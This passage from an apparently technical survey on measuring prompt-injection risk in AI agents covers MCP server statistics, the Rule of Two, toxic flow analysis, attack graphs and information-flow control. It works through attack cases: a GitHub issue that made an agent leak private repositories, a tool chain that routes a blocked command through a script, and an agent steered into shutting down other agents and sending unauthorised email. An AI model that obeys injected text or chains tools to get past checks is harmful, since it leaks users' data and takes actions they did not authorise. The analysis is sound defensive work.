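With $n$ channels, an attacker could send two fragments through any of $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The office assistant's four channels make six pairs, and ten channels would make 45. This is one way risk could grow faster than the count, although the attacker would need to write to both channels and get the agent to read both items in the same session.

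Some dangers also arise only when tools are combined. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated scan of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. The scan produced 27,123 reports of possible security problems, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. The researchers checked 150 reports by hand in an isolated environment and confirmed 124. Nineteen of the confirmed reports involved chains, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect of any of these with the last tool alone. The sample is small, but it supports the point that adding up scores for individual tools can miss these dangers.

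### Pynt's estimate for MCP servers

The best-known attempt to turn a number of connections into a probability comes from Pynt, which sells security software for APIs (the interfaces that connect programs). In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Pynt's chief security scientist, Yosef, checked whether each server processes input from an untrusted source and whether it exposes a sensitive capability, such as running code or reading files. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, 13% of the servers took untrusted input, 72% exposed a sensitive capability and 9% did both.

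Yosef then estimated how often a set of servers would be vulnerable as a whole, and gave figures from 9% for one server to 92% for ten. He did not disclose the formula. One can still ask what the published shares imply. If someone picks $n$ servers independently at random, the chance that the set includes at least one server that takes untrusted input and at least one with a sensitive capability (possibly the same server) is

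$$1 - 0.87^n - 0.28^n + 0.24^n$$

The first two subtractions remove sets in which no server takes untrusted input and sets in which no server has a sensitive capability. Sets that lack both have then been subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once. (The share of servers with neither property is 100 − 13 − 72 + 9 = 24%.)

| Servers | Pynt's estimate | Recomputation with independent draws | Most that a 13% share allows |
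|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 26% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 39% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 65% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 100% |

The third column is a recomputation, not a result from Pynt. The last column applies the upper bound from earlier. A set of servers is vulnerable in this sense only if at least one of them takes untrusted input. If each server has a 13% chance of taking it, a pair includes such a server at most 26% of the time, even if the servers aren't chosen independently. Pynt's 36% for two servers is therefore too high to be consistent with its own shares, and so are its figures for three and five.

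The estimates for three, five and ten servers are almost exactly what $1 - 0.78^n$ would give (52.5%, 71.1% and 91.7%), as if each server had a 22% chance of making the whole set vulnerable, but the formula gives 22% for a single server, not 9%. Yosef may reasonably have given more weight to popular servers, which may be more likely to read email or web pages, or used a broader definition of vulnerability for sets than for single servers. Without knowing the method, it is hard to tell what the curve measures, and Pynt has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

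Its meaning has also changed across reports. Yosef's page labels the sets "high-risk", and *MCP Poses Security Risks* gives the chance of a vulnerable configuration. VentureBeat reported a "92% probability of exploitation" and a threat that compounds exponentially with each server. A vulnerable configuration makes an attack possible, but an attacker still has to reach it and the model has to comply. If 92% of ten-server agents were vulnerable and attackers succeeded against one in 100 of those in a year, 0.92% of all ten-server agents would be compromised that year. Pynt's estimate also grows more slowly as servers are added, not exponentially. It rises by 27 percentage points with the second server but by only about four points per server between five and ten.

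(Yosef did attack real set-ups. In one, a web scraper fetched an attacker's page, a text formatter passed its contents on as commands, and a command-line tool ran them. This shows that such combinations can be exploited, but not how often anyone does so.)

The MCP census by Zhao and colleagues used a different definition of danger, looking for all three steps of a data theft rather than just two properties. A similar calculation using the census's confirmed shares gives a chance of about 1% that three randomly chosen servers cover all three steps, 4% for five servers and roughly 20% for ten. These figures are probably too low, as are the census totals behind them. Even so, the gap between 1% and 52% for three servers comes largely from the difference in definitions.

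People choose servers to suit their tasks, though, rather than at random. Someone who wants help with email and documents will install a server that reads mail and one that edits files. All three of the office assistant's servers bring in text that outsiders can write, and the assistant can send email, so its configuration is vulnerable by Yosef's criteria. An owner who can list the servers doesn't need to estimate how likely a typical list is to be vulnerable.

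### A weighted sum and a count of agents

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, use a weighted sum that includes more than the success rate:

$$\mathcal{A} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i\, I_i\, \gamma_i\, \lambda_i$$

For each way into the system, $P_i$ is the measured probability that an attack succeeds, and $I_i$ is the impact, meaning the share of the system's resources and credentials that the attacker can then reach. The factor $\gamma_i$ is the privilege the attacker gains, and $\lambda_i$ is how long the weakness goes unfixed. Jamshidi and colleagues scale each factor to between 0 and 1, so the total is at most $n$.

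For the office assistant, impact and privilege, like damage potential, are about the same for every channel. Persistence may differ, since a planted file can stay on the shared drive until somebody deletes it. If we set impact and privilege to 1 throughout, persistence to 1 for the files and, somewhat arbitrarily, to 0.5 for the other channels, LivePI's rates give

$$0.20 \times 0.5 + 0.34 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.5 + 1.00 \times 0.5 = 0.94$$

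out of a possible 4. The files now count for more than three times as much as the inbox, which seems sensible. But the 0.94 is a score, not a probability, and this causes trouble later in the same paper. To combine several agents, Jamshidi and colleagues put each agent's $\mathcal{A}$ into the independence formula as though it were a probability. Two agents with a score of 2 each would then have a combined score of $1 - (1-2)(1-2) = 0$. The formula works only if each agent's score has first been scaled to at most 1.

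The paper also proposes using entropy to measure how evenly the total is spread across the channels. A low value means one or two channels make up most of the total, so fixing those will remove most of the risk, while a high value suggests broader defences. Entropy is useful for planning but cannot replace the total, because halving every weight leaves it unchanged.

The paper's experiments counted agents rather than channels. Several agents proposed actions in parallel, and under the "any-agent" rule the system carried out an action if at least one agent proposed it. Each configuration had 800 trials.

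| Agents | Compromised, any-agent rule | $1 - 0.76^n$ | Compromised, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

The any-agent results are very close to the independence formula with a 24% rate per agent. This is a little surprising, since the agents share three underlying models and might be expected to fall for the same attacks. Taken at face value, the result means near-independence is possible in some systems. However, the curve is not evidence about channels, because it describes seven agents that each have their own chance to go wrong rather than seven channels feeding one agent.

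The results for the majority rule make the whole table harder to interpret. Under this rule, the system acted only if at least half of the agents, or four of seven, proposed the same action. If each agent is compromised 24% of the time, an average trial has 7 × 0.24 = 1.68 compromised agents. But if at least four were compromised in 48% of trials, those trials alone would bring the average to at least 4 × 0.48 = 1.92. The reported 48% is therefore impossible at a 24% rate, even if the agents are not independent. If they were independent, the figure would be about 6%.

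The agents in the larger groups may have been more vulnerable. Elsewhere in the paper, the three models have success rates of 31% to 37% under prompt injection. That could explain the majority results, but then the close match with $1 - 0.76^n$ would be partly a coincidence. The safest conclusion is the qualitative one that letting any one of several agents trigger an action is riskier than requiring agreement.

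### The weakest path and the full surface

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) reports both the maximum and a broader measure. Its method starts from a specific harm, such as the theft of customer records, and works backwards through an *attack tree*. The harm is at the top, the objectives that the attacker must all achieve are below it, and the ways of achieving each objective are below that objective. An analyst rates the likelihood of each way as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the controls in place.

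Within an objective, the attacker needs only one way to work, so MATRA takes the highest rating. Across objectives, all must succeed, so it takes the lowest of those results:

$$L = \min_{j}\ \max_{i \in V_j}\ \ell_i$$

where $V_j$ is the set of ways to achieve objective $j$ and $\ell_i$ is the rating of way $i$. A table then combines this likelihood with the severity of the harm into a risk score from 1 to 9.

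In the main example, a small business uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails, and a malicious customer wants other customers' records. The attacker must manipulate the model and get the data out. Both are highly likely by default, and the risk is 9. Running the agent's commands in an isolated container without network access blocks one way out, but the agent can still email the data or place it in a web address that the owner's chat application loads automatically, so the risk stays at 9. It falls to 3 only when the owner also restricts whom the agent can email and removes suspicious web addresses from its replies. The model remains as easy to manipulate, since the business can't stop reading customers' emails.

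The container closes a real path without changing the weakest one, which is why Van hamme and colleagues also report the *full attack surface*, the total exposure over all feasible paths. An owner who saw only the 9 might remove the container as useless. If they saw only that the number of paths was shrinking, they might stop before closing the last easy one.

In the min-max rule, taking the maximum underestimates risk because it ignores the advantage an attacker gains from having several options. If ten independent paths each work 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one works, but the rule gives 20%. Taking the minimum overestimates risk because it ignores the difficulty of doing several things in a row. Two independent objectives with a 50% chance each succeed together 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate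 risk when several moderate paths interact, and they leave a more formal way of combining paths to future work.

For the office assistant, the coarse ratings are a bigger limitation. Suppose the owner rates the chance that an attack succeeds as high through the chat, moderate through the files and the inbox, and low through the web. Sending a persuasive message takes little skill, and for such an easy attack MATRA's tables convert a moderate chance of success into a high overall likelihood, so the chat, the files and the inbox are all rated high. If the assistant can also email private data to anyone, the theft of that data scores 9. Disconnecting the chat leaves the score at 9, although it lowers the highest of LivePI's figures from 100% to 34%. The improvement appears only in the full attack surface, which has one path fewer.

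## Which channels can lead to a harmful action

The office assistant's four channels are dangerous mainly because the assistant can also send email and edit files. If it could only show its user summaries of what it read, it might still mislead the user, but it couldn't forward the mailbox to anyone. Several methods therefore search for routes from an untrusted source to a harmful action, with little emphasis on the number of channels.

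### The GitHub case

Developers use GitHub to store code in *repositories*, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that needed no other access. The user in the demonstration had a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private ones, and had connected the Claude Desktop application to GitHub's official MCP server. The attack went as follows:

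1. The attacker files an issue on the public repository, with instructions for any agent that reads it.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent fetches the issues, and the attacker's text enters its prompt.
4. The agent follows the text and reads the user's private repositories, which it can open through the same server.
5. The agent puts what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where the attacker can read it.

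The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, published details of the private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

All the tools were genuine and worked as intended, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. Among other remedies, it proposes a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such rules. Under this rule the agent still reads the hostile issue, so its count of untrusted channels stays the same, but the attack fails at step 4.

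### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses the GitHub attack as an example of a more general pattern. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with all three to steal data. Even without an email tool, an agent can leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Willison lists more than a dozen such attacks on commercial products and says that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route used to send data out, so an injection could still manipulate the model but could no longer get the data to the attacker.

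In October 2025, Meta published its Rule of Two, which builds on the trifecta and on an older rule for Google's browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
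- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check.

Email-Bot, a hypothetical mail assistant, has all three properties, so a spam email can make it forward the user's inbox. Meta gives three ways to prevent this. Email-Bot could process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which removes [A]. It could run in a test environment with no real mail, which removes [B]. Or it could still read strangers' email but send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which removes [C].

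An agent's properties may also change during a session. It could browse the web without access to anything private, then lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the prompt.

The number of channels plays almost no role in either scheme. If $n$ is the number of untrusted channels and $B$ and $C$ are 1 when the agent has the property and 0 when it does not, the Rule of Two raises an alarm when

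$$\mathbf{1}[n \ge 1] \cdot B \cdot C = 1$$

where $\mathbf{1}[n \ge 1]$ is 1 if there is at least one untrusted channel. One channel therefore counts as much as twenty. The office assistant triggers the alarm with four channels and would still trigger it after its owner had disconnected any three.

This makes sense against a determined attacker, who needs only one way in. Willison similarly points out that catching 95% of attacks, as some filters are supposed to, is a failing grade in web security. But the rule is little help to an owner who can't avoid the combination and has to choose between two versions of an agent. Under the rule, an assistant that reads only a well-defended inbox counts the same as one that also takes instructions from everyone in a group chat, and the model the agent runs on makes no difference. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until developers can reliably detect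 and refuse injections.

### Harm without private data

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only data theft, while the new rule also covers state changes. On reflection, he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to anything private.

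Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not just private ones. An agent without [B] may write and communicate only where it can't affect anything important to its user, such as inside a sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk".

With this reply, the rule still holds, but [B] and [C] overlap. A tool that can delete a company's database gives an agent both access to a sensitive system and the power to change state. For destructive attacks, the rule therefore has only two separate conditions, untrusted input and a tool that can do damage. Invariant Labs' security scanner treats data leaks and destructive attacks separately. According to its *Issue Code Reference*, a data leak requires an untrusted-content tool, a private-data tool and a public sink, while a destructive attack requires only an untrusted-content tool and a destructive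 one. A single tool can fill several of these roles.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests. A run violates confidentiality if protected data reaches a place the attacker controls. It violates integrity if the agent takes a high-impact action with a target or setting the attacker chose, such as a wallet address, without passing the required checks.

An agent can do a lot of harm without stealing data. *Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment in which someone other than the agent's owner steered it through an external document that it treated as its constitution. The agent tried to shut down other agents, removed users from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the document with other agents without being asked. The office assistant could do similar damage with its file-editing tool alone, for example by changing the bank details on a supplier's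 invoice.

Meta acknowledges that the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its replies. It also acknowledges that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Misinformation can also cause serious harm. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) attacked a travel planner and found that a hostile website could get it to recommend a dangerous location as a good restaurant. The traveller would then take the harmful action, which would not appear in a list of the agent's tools.

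### Toxic flow analysis

In July 2025, Invariant Labs introduced *toxic flow analysis*, which automatically looks for dangerous combinations of tools. Snyk, which had just bought Invariant Labs, describes the method in *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). The analysis first graphs the orders in which an agent might use its tools and labels each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would lead to a security violation. In the GitHub case, each tool is harmless alone, but the sequence is toxic because the tool that lists issues brings in untrusted text, the tool that reads repositories exposes private code, and the tool that opens pull requests can publish that code.

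The marks make it possible to recognise the same attack in different tools. Snyk describes an attack that begins with a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. The attacker's text could instead come from a public pull request, and the private data could come from a database rather than the user's files. The MCP census by Zhao and colleagues suggests that such combinations are easy to assemble by accident.

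The results depend on the marks, which Snyk assigns with AI classifiers. Neither announcement explains how the scores are calculated. Marking tools individually can also miss private information spread across several tools. *MCP-38* (2026) gives the example of a name, a location and a schedule from separate sources, which may each be harmless but together reveal where somebody will be. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) still recommends the method as a primary technique for examining agents, whether or not they use MCP.

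Invariant Labs argues that a proper analysis has to consider every combination of tools. Each tool is either in a combination or not, so $n$ tools have $2^n$ combinations, including the empty one. The office assistant has nine tools, seven that read its channels and two that send email and edit files.

| Tools | Combinations ($2^n$) | Ordered pairs ($n(n-1)$) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 72 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 380 |
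| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,560 |

Adding a calculator doubles the number of possible tool combinations just as adding a web fetcher does, so exponential growth in combinations doesn't mean that risk grows exponentially. Most combinations need no separate check, because adding tools to a dangerous combination leaves it dangerous. For data theft, you only need to find every set of one untrusted source, one private-data tool and one tool that can send data out. If 30 tools were divided equally among these roles, there would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 such sets, compared with about a billion combinations.

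Some attacks need a longer sequence. *Agent Smith in Action* gives the example of a server whose command-line tool blocks dangerous commands, such as one that deletes files. An attacker can have the agent use a second tool to write the blocked command into a script, then use the command-line tool to run the script. That tool checks only the request to run the script, so the check passes.

To find such chains, the researchers used a language model to judge, for each ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second or make it usable. On a sample of 100 servers, the model rejected 79% of 9,871 proposed links. A program then kept the chains that began with untrusted input, ended in a harmful action and had at most four tools. Across all the servers in the study, 40.5% of the reported chains had two tools, 33.7% had three and 25.8% had four.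 Since a quarter of the chains were at the four-tool limit, the search probably missed longer ones. It also treated each server separately, so it could not find, for example, a chain that reads a web page through one server and sends email through another.

### Distance from input to action

Dehghantanha proposes measuring how close untrusted input is to a privileged action. The agent is drawn as a graph whose nodes are stages, such as the inbox, the model and the email tool, and whose arrows show which stage can influence which. If $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs and $\Pi$ the set of privileged actions, the *privilege-escalation distance* is

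$$\text{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \text{dist}(u, \pi)$$

where $\text{dist}(u, \pi)$ is the number of arrows on the shortest path from $u$ to $\pi$. A higher number means that an attack has to get past more barriers.

In the office assistant, an email influences the model, and the model can call the email tool, so the distance is two. The distance is also two for the other channels, so removing three of them would not change it. Adding a checking stage between the model and its tools would raise the distance to three. Every arrow normally counts as one, so a check that stops 1% of attacks would raise the distance as much as a check that stops 99%.

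The distance also differs from the number of steps the agent takes. An agent might read a hostile document at step 5, save part of it in a note at step 6 and retrieve the note at step 24, just before sending an email. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) measured how misleading the step count can be. They ran four models on 15 long tasks with six attacks each, 360 runs in total. For 454 pairs of an injection and a later sensitive action, they compared the number of steps between the two with the shortest route through recorded links, such as the link between saving a note and reading it.

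The route through the links was shorter in 96.9% of pairs. The median pair was 23 steps apart, but only 12 by the shortest route. Without the links between each tool call and its own result, the share was still 91.0%, but the median saving fell from nine steps to three. In a set of banking tasks, which were much shorter and had no notes, the route through the links was shorter in only 33.8% of pairs.

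Hossain and Haldar found that a shortcut did not reliably make an attack more likely to succeed. In the 274 pairs from two older OpenAI models, the size of the shortcut had no clear effect once they controlled for the number of steps, the type of attack and the model. The model had a far larger effect. Attacks succeeded in 68.9% of runs with GPT-4o and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting steps can therefore make untrusted text seem safely distant when it is not, but a short distance is weak evidence that an attack will work.

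### Scoring whole paths

An *attack graph* can assign a probability to each step instead of counting all steps equally. Gandhi and colleagues build such graphs for multi-agent systems. Their program takes a list of facts, such as which agents communicate and which weaknesses each model has, and applies rules about what an attacker could achieve next. In an automated email responder, one path starts with a malicious email, passes through the agent that fetches mail and then the agent that sorts it, and ends in a leak of private data.

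A rule's score is multiplied by the scores of all its preconditions, because the attacker needs every one of them. If several rules lead to the same goal, the program takes the best route:

$$r(g) = \max_{k \to g} \Big( \rho_k \prod_{i \in \text{pre}(k)} r(i) \Big)$$

where $r(g)$ is the risk of goal $g$, $\rho_k$ is the score of a rule $k$ that leads to it, and $\text{pre}(k)$ is the set of that rule's preconditions. The program ranks the paths by the score of their final goals. A path with two steps that each work 10% of the time scores 1%, while a path with four steps that each work 90% of the time scores 66%. Privilege-escalation distance would rank the two-step path as the greater danger.

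Multiplying the success rates of each step can understate the risk in an agent with a single model. Suppose half of all attacks take over the agent, and an agent that has been taken over completes every later step. The chance of success is then 50% however long the path is, but multiplying 50% over three steps gives 12.5%. The success rates may also not apply to a different agent using the same model, because Gandhi and colleagues draw them from a database of 44 records, based on three papers and their own attacks.

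Risk depends on both likelihood and impact. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) calculates likelihood from the steps along a path but assigns impact only to the path's final goal. This avoids counting a harmless intermediate step, such as reading a private file that never leaves the system, as damage.

### Eight pairs in the office assistant

A simpler measure is the number of *source-sink pairs*, meaning combinations of an untrusted source and a harmful action it could trigger. With $s$ sources and $k$ sinks that all share one prompt, there are $s \times k$ pairs. The office assistant has four sources and two sinks, so it has eight:

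| Version of the assistant | Plain channel count | Source-sink pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 8 |
| Without the group chat | 3 | 6 |
| Without sending email | 4 | 4 |
| Without editing files | 4 | 4 |

Removing any source removes two pairs, and removing either sink removes four. The difference grows with the number of sources. If the assistant had 20 sources and two sinks, removing a source would remove two of the 40 pairs, while removing a sink would remove 20. Restricting what an agent can do therefore lowers the pair count.

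The result depends on listing every sink. The assistant's web fetcher can also send data out, and counting it as a third sink gives 12 pairs. If the owner removed the email tool, eight pairs would remain, and an attacker could still steal private data through the fetcher. Disconnecting the web would leave six, because it would remove both a source and a sink. Limiting the fetcher to a fixed list of addresses would stop an attacker from using it to steal data, while leaving the assistant some web access.

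The owner can also reduce the number of pairs without giving up any tools. Suppose one session reads the web and the chat but can only answer the user, and a separate session reads the inbox and the files and has both original sinks. Ignoring the web fetcher, this leaves 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. The separation fails if text passes between the sessions, for instance when the user pastes a web summary into the second one. Within a single session, run-time labels on untrusted data can block some paths.

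### Severity and human approval

Pair counts treat every pair as equally bad. Removing either the email tool or the editing tool leaves four pairs, but a sent email is hard to take back, while the owner can often restore an earlier version of an edited file. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a system that chooses which tools to give an agent for a task and adds a penalty of 0 for each low-risk tool, 1 for medium-risk and 4 for high-risk. If we apply these penalties to pairs and rate sending email as high-risk and editing files as medium-risk, the assistant's eight pairs score 4 × (4 + 1) = 20. The score falls to 4 without the email tool, 16 without the editing tool, and 15 without one source.

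The exact penalties are a matter of judgement, and the paper acknowledges that a tool can be harmless alone but dangerous in a sequence. For example, editing a file is a minor action unless another program then runs that file. Pairs also differ in how likely an attack is to succeed. Sakib and colleagues found that success depends strongly on the attacker's goal, so one rate per channel may not be enough, and the owner might need eight measurements instead of four.

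Human approval is harder to score because it only partly closes a pair. If the user has to approve every email and would catch three-quarters of the harmful ones, the four email pairs count as about one open pair, and the total falls from eight to five. But the share of harmful emails a user would catch is hard to know in advance, and it can change. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs reports that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The email pairs would then count in full again, even though the agent's tools had not changed.

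Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an approval request. *MCP-38* lists approval dialogs with too little context as a threat, because a misleading description can persuade someone to grant a dangerous permission. A dialog that only asks whether the assistant may send an email is weak protection, but if it also shows the recipient, the full text and any attachments, the user has a fair chance of noticing that the assistant is about to send private mail to a stranger. Users are also more likely to read a dialog they see twice a week than one they see fifty times a day, so an owner may get more protection by requiring approval only for new recipients or attachments.

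## Tracking untrusted data while the agent runs

The office assistant's eight source-sink pairs are routes an attack could take, but many sessions use none of them. No stranger can have influenced an email that the user dictates before the assistant has read anything, but one could have influenced an email that the assistant writes after reading the inbox. *Taint tracking* distinguishes these cases by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label along as the agent works. *Information-flow control* adds rules about which labels an action may have.

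### Labels and how they combine

The theory dates from 1976, when Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels in a *lattice*. Some labels in a lattice are more restrictive than others, and any two have a *join*, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to AI agents. Their simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), which combine as follows:

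$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U, \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

A summary of a trusted memo and a stranger's email is therefore untrusted, even if nearly all of it comes from the memo.

Labels can also protect secrets. Each label then lists the people who may read the data, and a text based on two sources may be read only by people who may read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant answering mail for a user called Alex. An email from Priya contains sales figures, and its readers are {Alex, Priya}. An email from Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has the readers {Alex, Marco}. A reply based on both emails has only {Alex} as its readers, so the assistant may not send it to Marco without asking. This example involves no attack, so the same labels can also catch honest mistakes.

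### One email, step by step

A *planner* is the software that decides what to send to the model and which of the model's tool calls to run. Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES from a simpler one that labels every message. Suppose the office assistant runs on the simpler planner, and its user asks it to summarise the newest email, which is from a stranger, and send the summary to a manager.

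| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's rules and the user's request enter the prompt | Trusted | Trusted |
| The model requests the inbox tool | Trusted | Trusted |
| The tool returns the stranger's email | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The model requests the send-email tool | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The context's label is the join of the labels of everything in it, and each tool call inherits that label. Before running a call, the planner checks it against a policy. The policy allows reading mail in any context because reading is not consequential. It requires both the call and its arguments to be trusted for consequential actions such as sending mail. The planner therefore blocks the last step or, in some systems, asks the user to approve it.

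It would do the same if the email were a harmless invitation to lunch. The model's output takes the label of its whole prompt because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt the model used. This is wasteful, but clever wording doesn't help the attacker because the check ignores wording.

A second policy allows the agent to send data if every recipient is already allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent send data if the call satisfies either policy. Under this rule, the assistant could reply to the stranger after reading only the stranger's email, because the reply would contain nothing secret. It couldn't reply after opening a private file. An attacker might still trigger a reply, but couldn't use it to steal the file.

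### What the labels do to the count

Once the assistant has read one untrusted item, reading from a second untrusted channel doesn't change the label, because $U \sqcup U = U$. The policy would allow and block the same calls even if the assistant went on to read ten web pages and the group chat. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, uses this property. If it has to show the model one piece of untrusted text that the user has not approved, it shows the model all the untrusted text it has stored, since hiding the rest would have no benefit.

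More detailed labels can change this. Costa and colleagues mention a version in which the integrity label is the set of people who could have written the data, and joining two labels takes the union of their sets. A second channel may then add names to the set, unless the first was an inbox that anyone can write to. A second source can also shorten the list of permitted readers, as Marco's email did. Whatever the label, another channel gives attackers another way to get text in front of the model.

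For a policy with two integrity labels, a better measure than the number of channels is the share of harmful-action calls that the agent makes under an untrusted label:

$$\text{tainted share} = \frac{\text{calls to sinks with label } U}{\text{all calls to sinks}}$$

An owner can calculate it from the agent's logs. Suppose the office assistant's log for a month contains 100 calls that sent email or edited a file:

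| Untrusted channels read earlier in the session | Calls to sinks |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Inbox only | 25 |
| Shared files only | 12 |
| Web only | 6 |
| Group chat only | 2 |
| More than one | 25 |

These invented numbers show how the measure works. The tainted share is 70%. Disconnecting the group chat would clear at most two calls, because the 25 calls in the last row would still depend on another untrusted source. Disconnecting the inbox would clear 25 calls and reduce the share to 45%. The plain count would fall from four to three in both cases.

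If those 25 calls were replies to email, removing the inbox would remove them too, leaving 45 tainted calls out of 75, or 60%. The share could also fall just because the user dictated more emails, so the number of tainted calls is worth reporting too. Neither figure depends on how well the model resists attacks, so both measure exposure rather than the chance of compromise.

Kolluri and colleagues measure something very similar, the number of calls that need a person's approval in the tasks an agent completes. Without labels, a cautious agent has to ask about every consequential call. Such an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the whole AgentDojo benchmark. With labels, the same agent had to ask only about calls that broke the policy, which averaged 32.4, or roughly two-thirds of its consequential calls. The tainted share was probably somewhat higher,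 because the rule about permitted readers lets some tainted calls through.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

If every output takes on the labels of all its inputs, eventually everything has the most restrictive label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label explosion*. It would happen quickly in the office assistant because all four of its channels are untrusted. Most sessions would become untrusted at the first read, and the user would then have to approve almost every email.

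FIDES reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt. When a tool returns something that would change the context's label, FIDES stores it in a *variable* and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with three requests.

The first task is to send the three latest emails to a colleague as a chat message. The model requests the emails, receives variables and passes them to the messaging tool. The decision to send and the choice of recipient are trusted. Only the message text is untrusted, and a policy can allow that.

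The second request is for a summary of those emails, so some model has to read them. FIDES passes them to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and puts its summary in a new variable. Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

The third request is to create a calendar entry if someone asks for a meeting in one of the emails, so the next action depends on the emails' content. FIDES can open the variable and accept an untrusted context, or it can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer. The second option leaves an attacker much less room to influence the plan.

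Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. It does in only 5% of tasks in the workspace suite, compared with 43.8% in banking, where a typical task is to open a bill and pay it. Hiding text should therefore suit the office assistant fairly well, but it protects only the choice of actions. A hostile email can still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary, which the assistant would send to the manager.

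Prudentia adds *endorsement*, which lets the user review a piece of untrusted text and mark it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia also gives the model the policies so that it can plan around them. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for the agent with labels but no variables. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

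These experiments assume that the person reviewing a request decides correctly. Endorsement makes each decision matter more, because a user who overlooks one hostile item in the to-do list approves it along with the other nine.

### CaMeL's fixed plans

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the dual LLM pattern more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program, in restricted Python, that sets out the steps of the task. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted text. An email that arrives partway through the task can change a variable's value but can't add a step.

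An attacker can misdirect a program by changing a value it uses, even when its steps are fixed. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest email. Whoever wrote the email controls the address, so the program may send the contract to an attacker while following its plan exactly. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both before every tool call. If the contract's permitted readers don't include the attacker, the interpreter won't send it.

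These checks can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, but two teams that reran CaMeL with its policies on found large losses. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that it completed 37.5% of runs in the banking suite, about half as many as with the policies off. For *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran it on the 21 Slack tasks with four recent models. Depending on the model, it completed 13 to 17 tasks with the policies off and four to six with them on.

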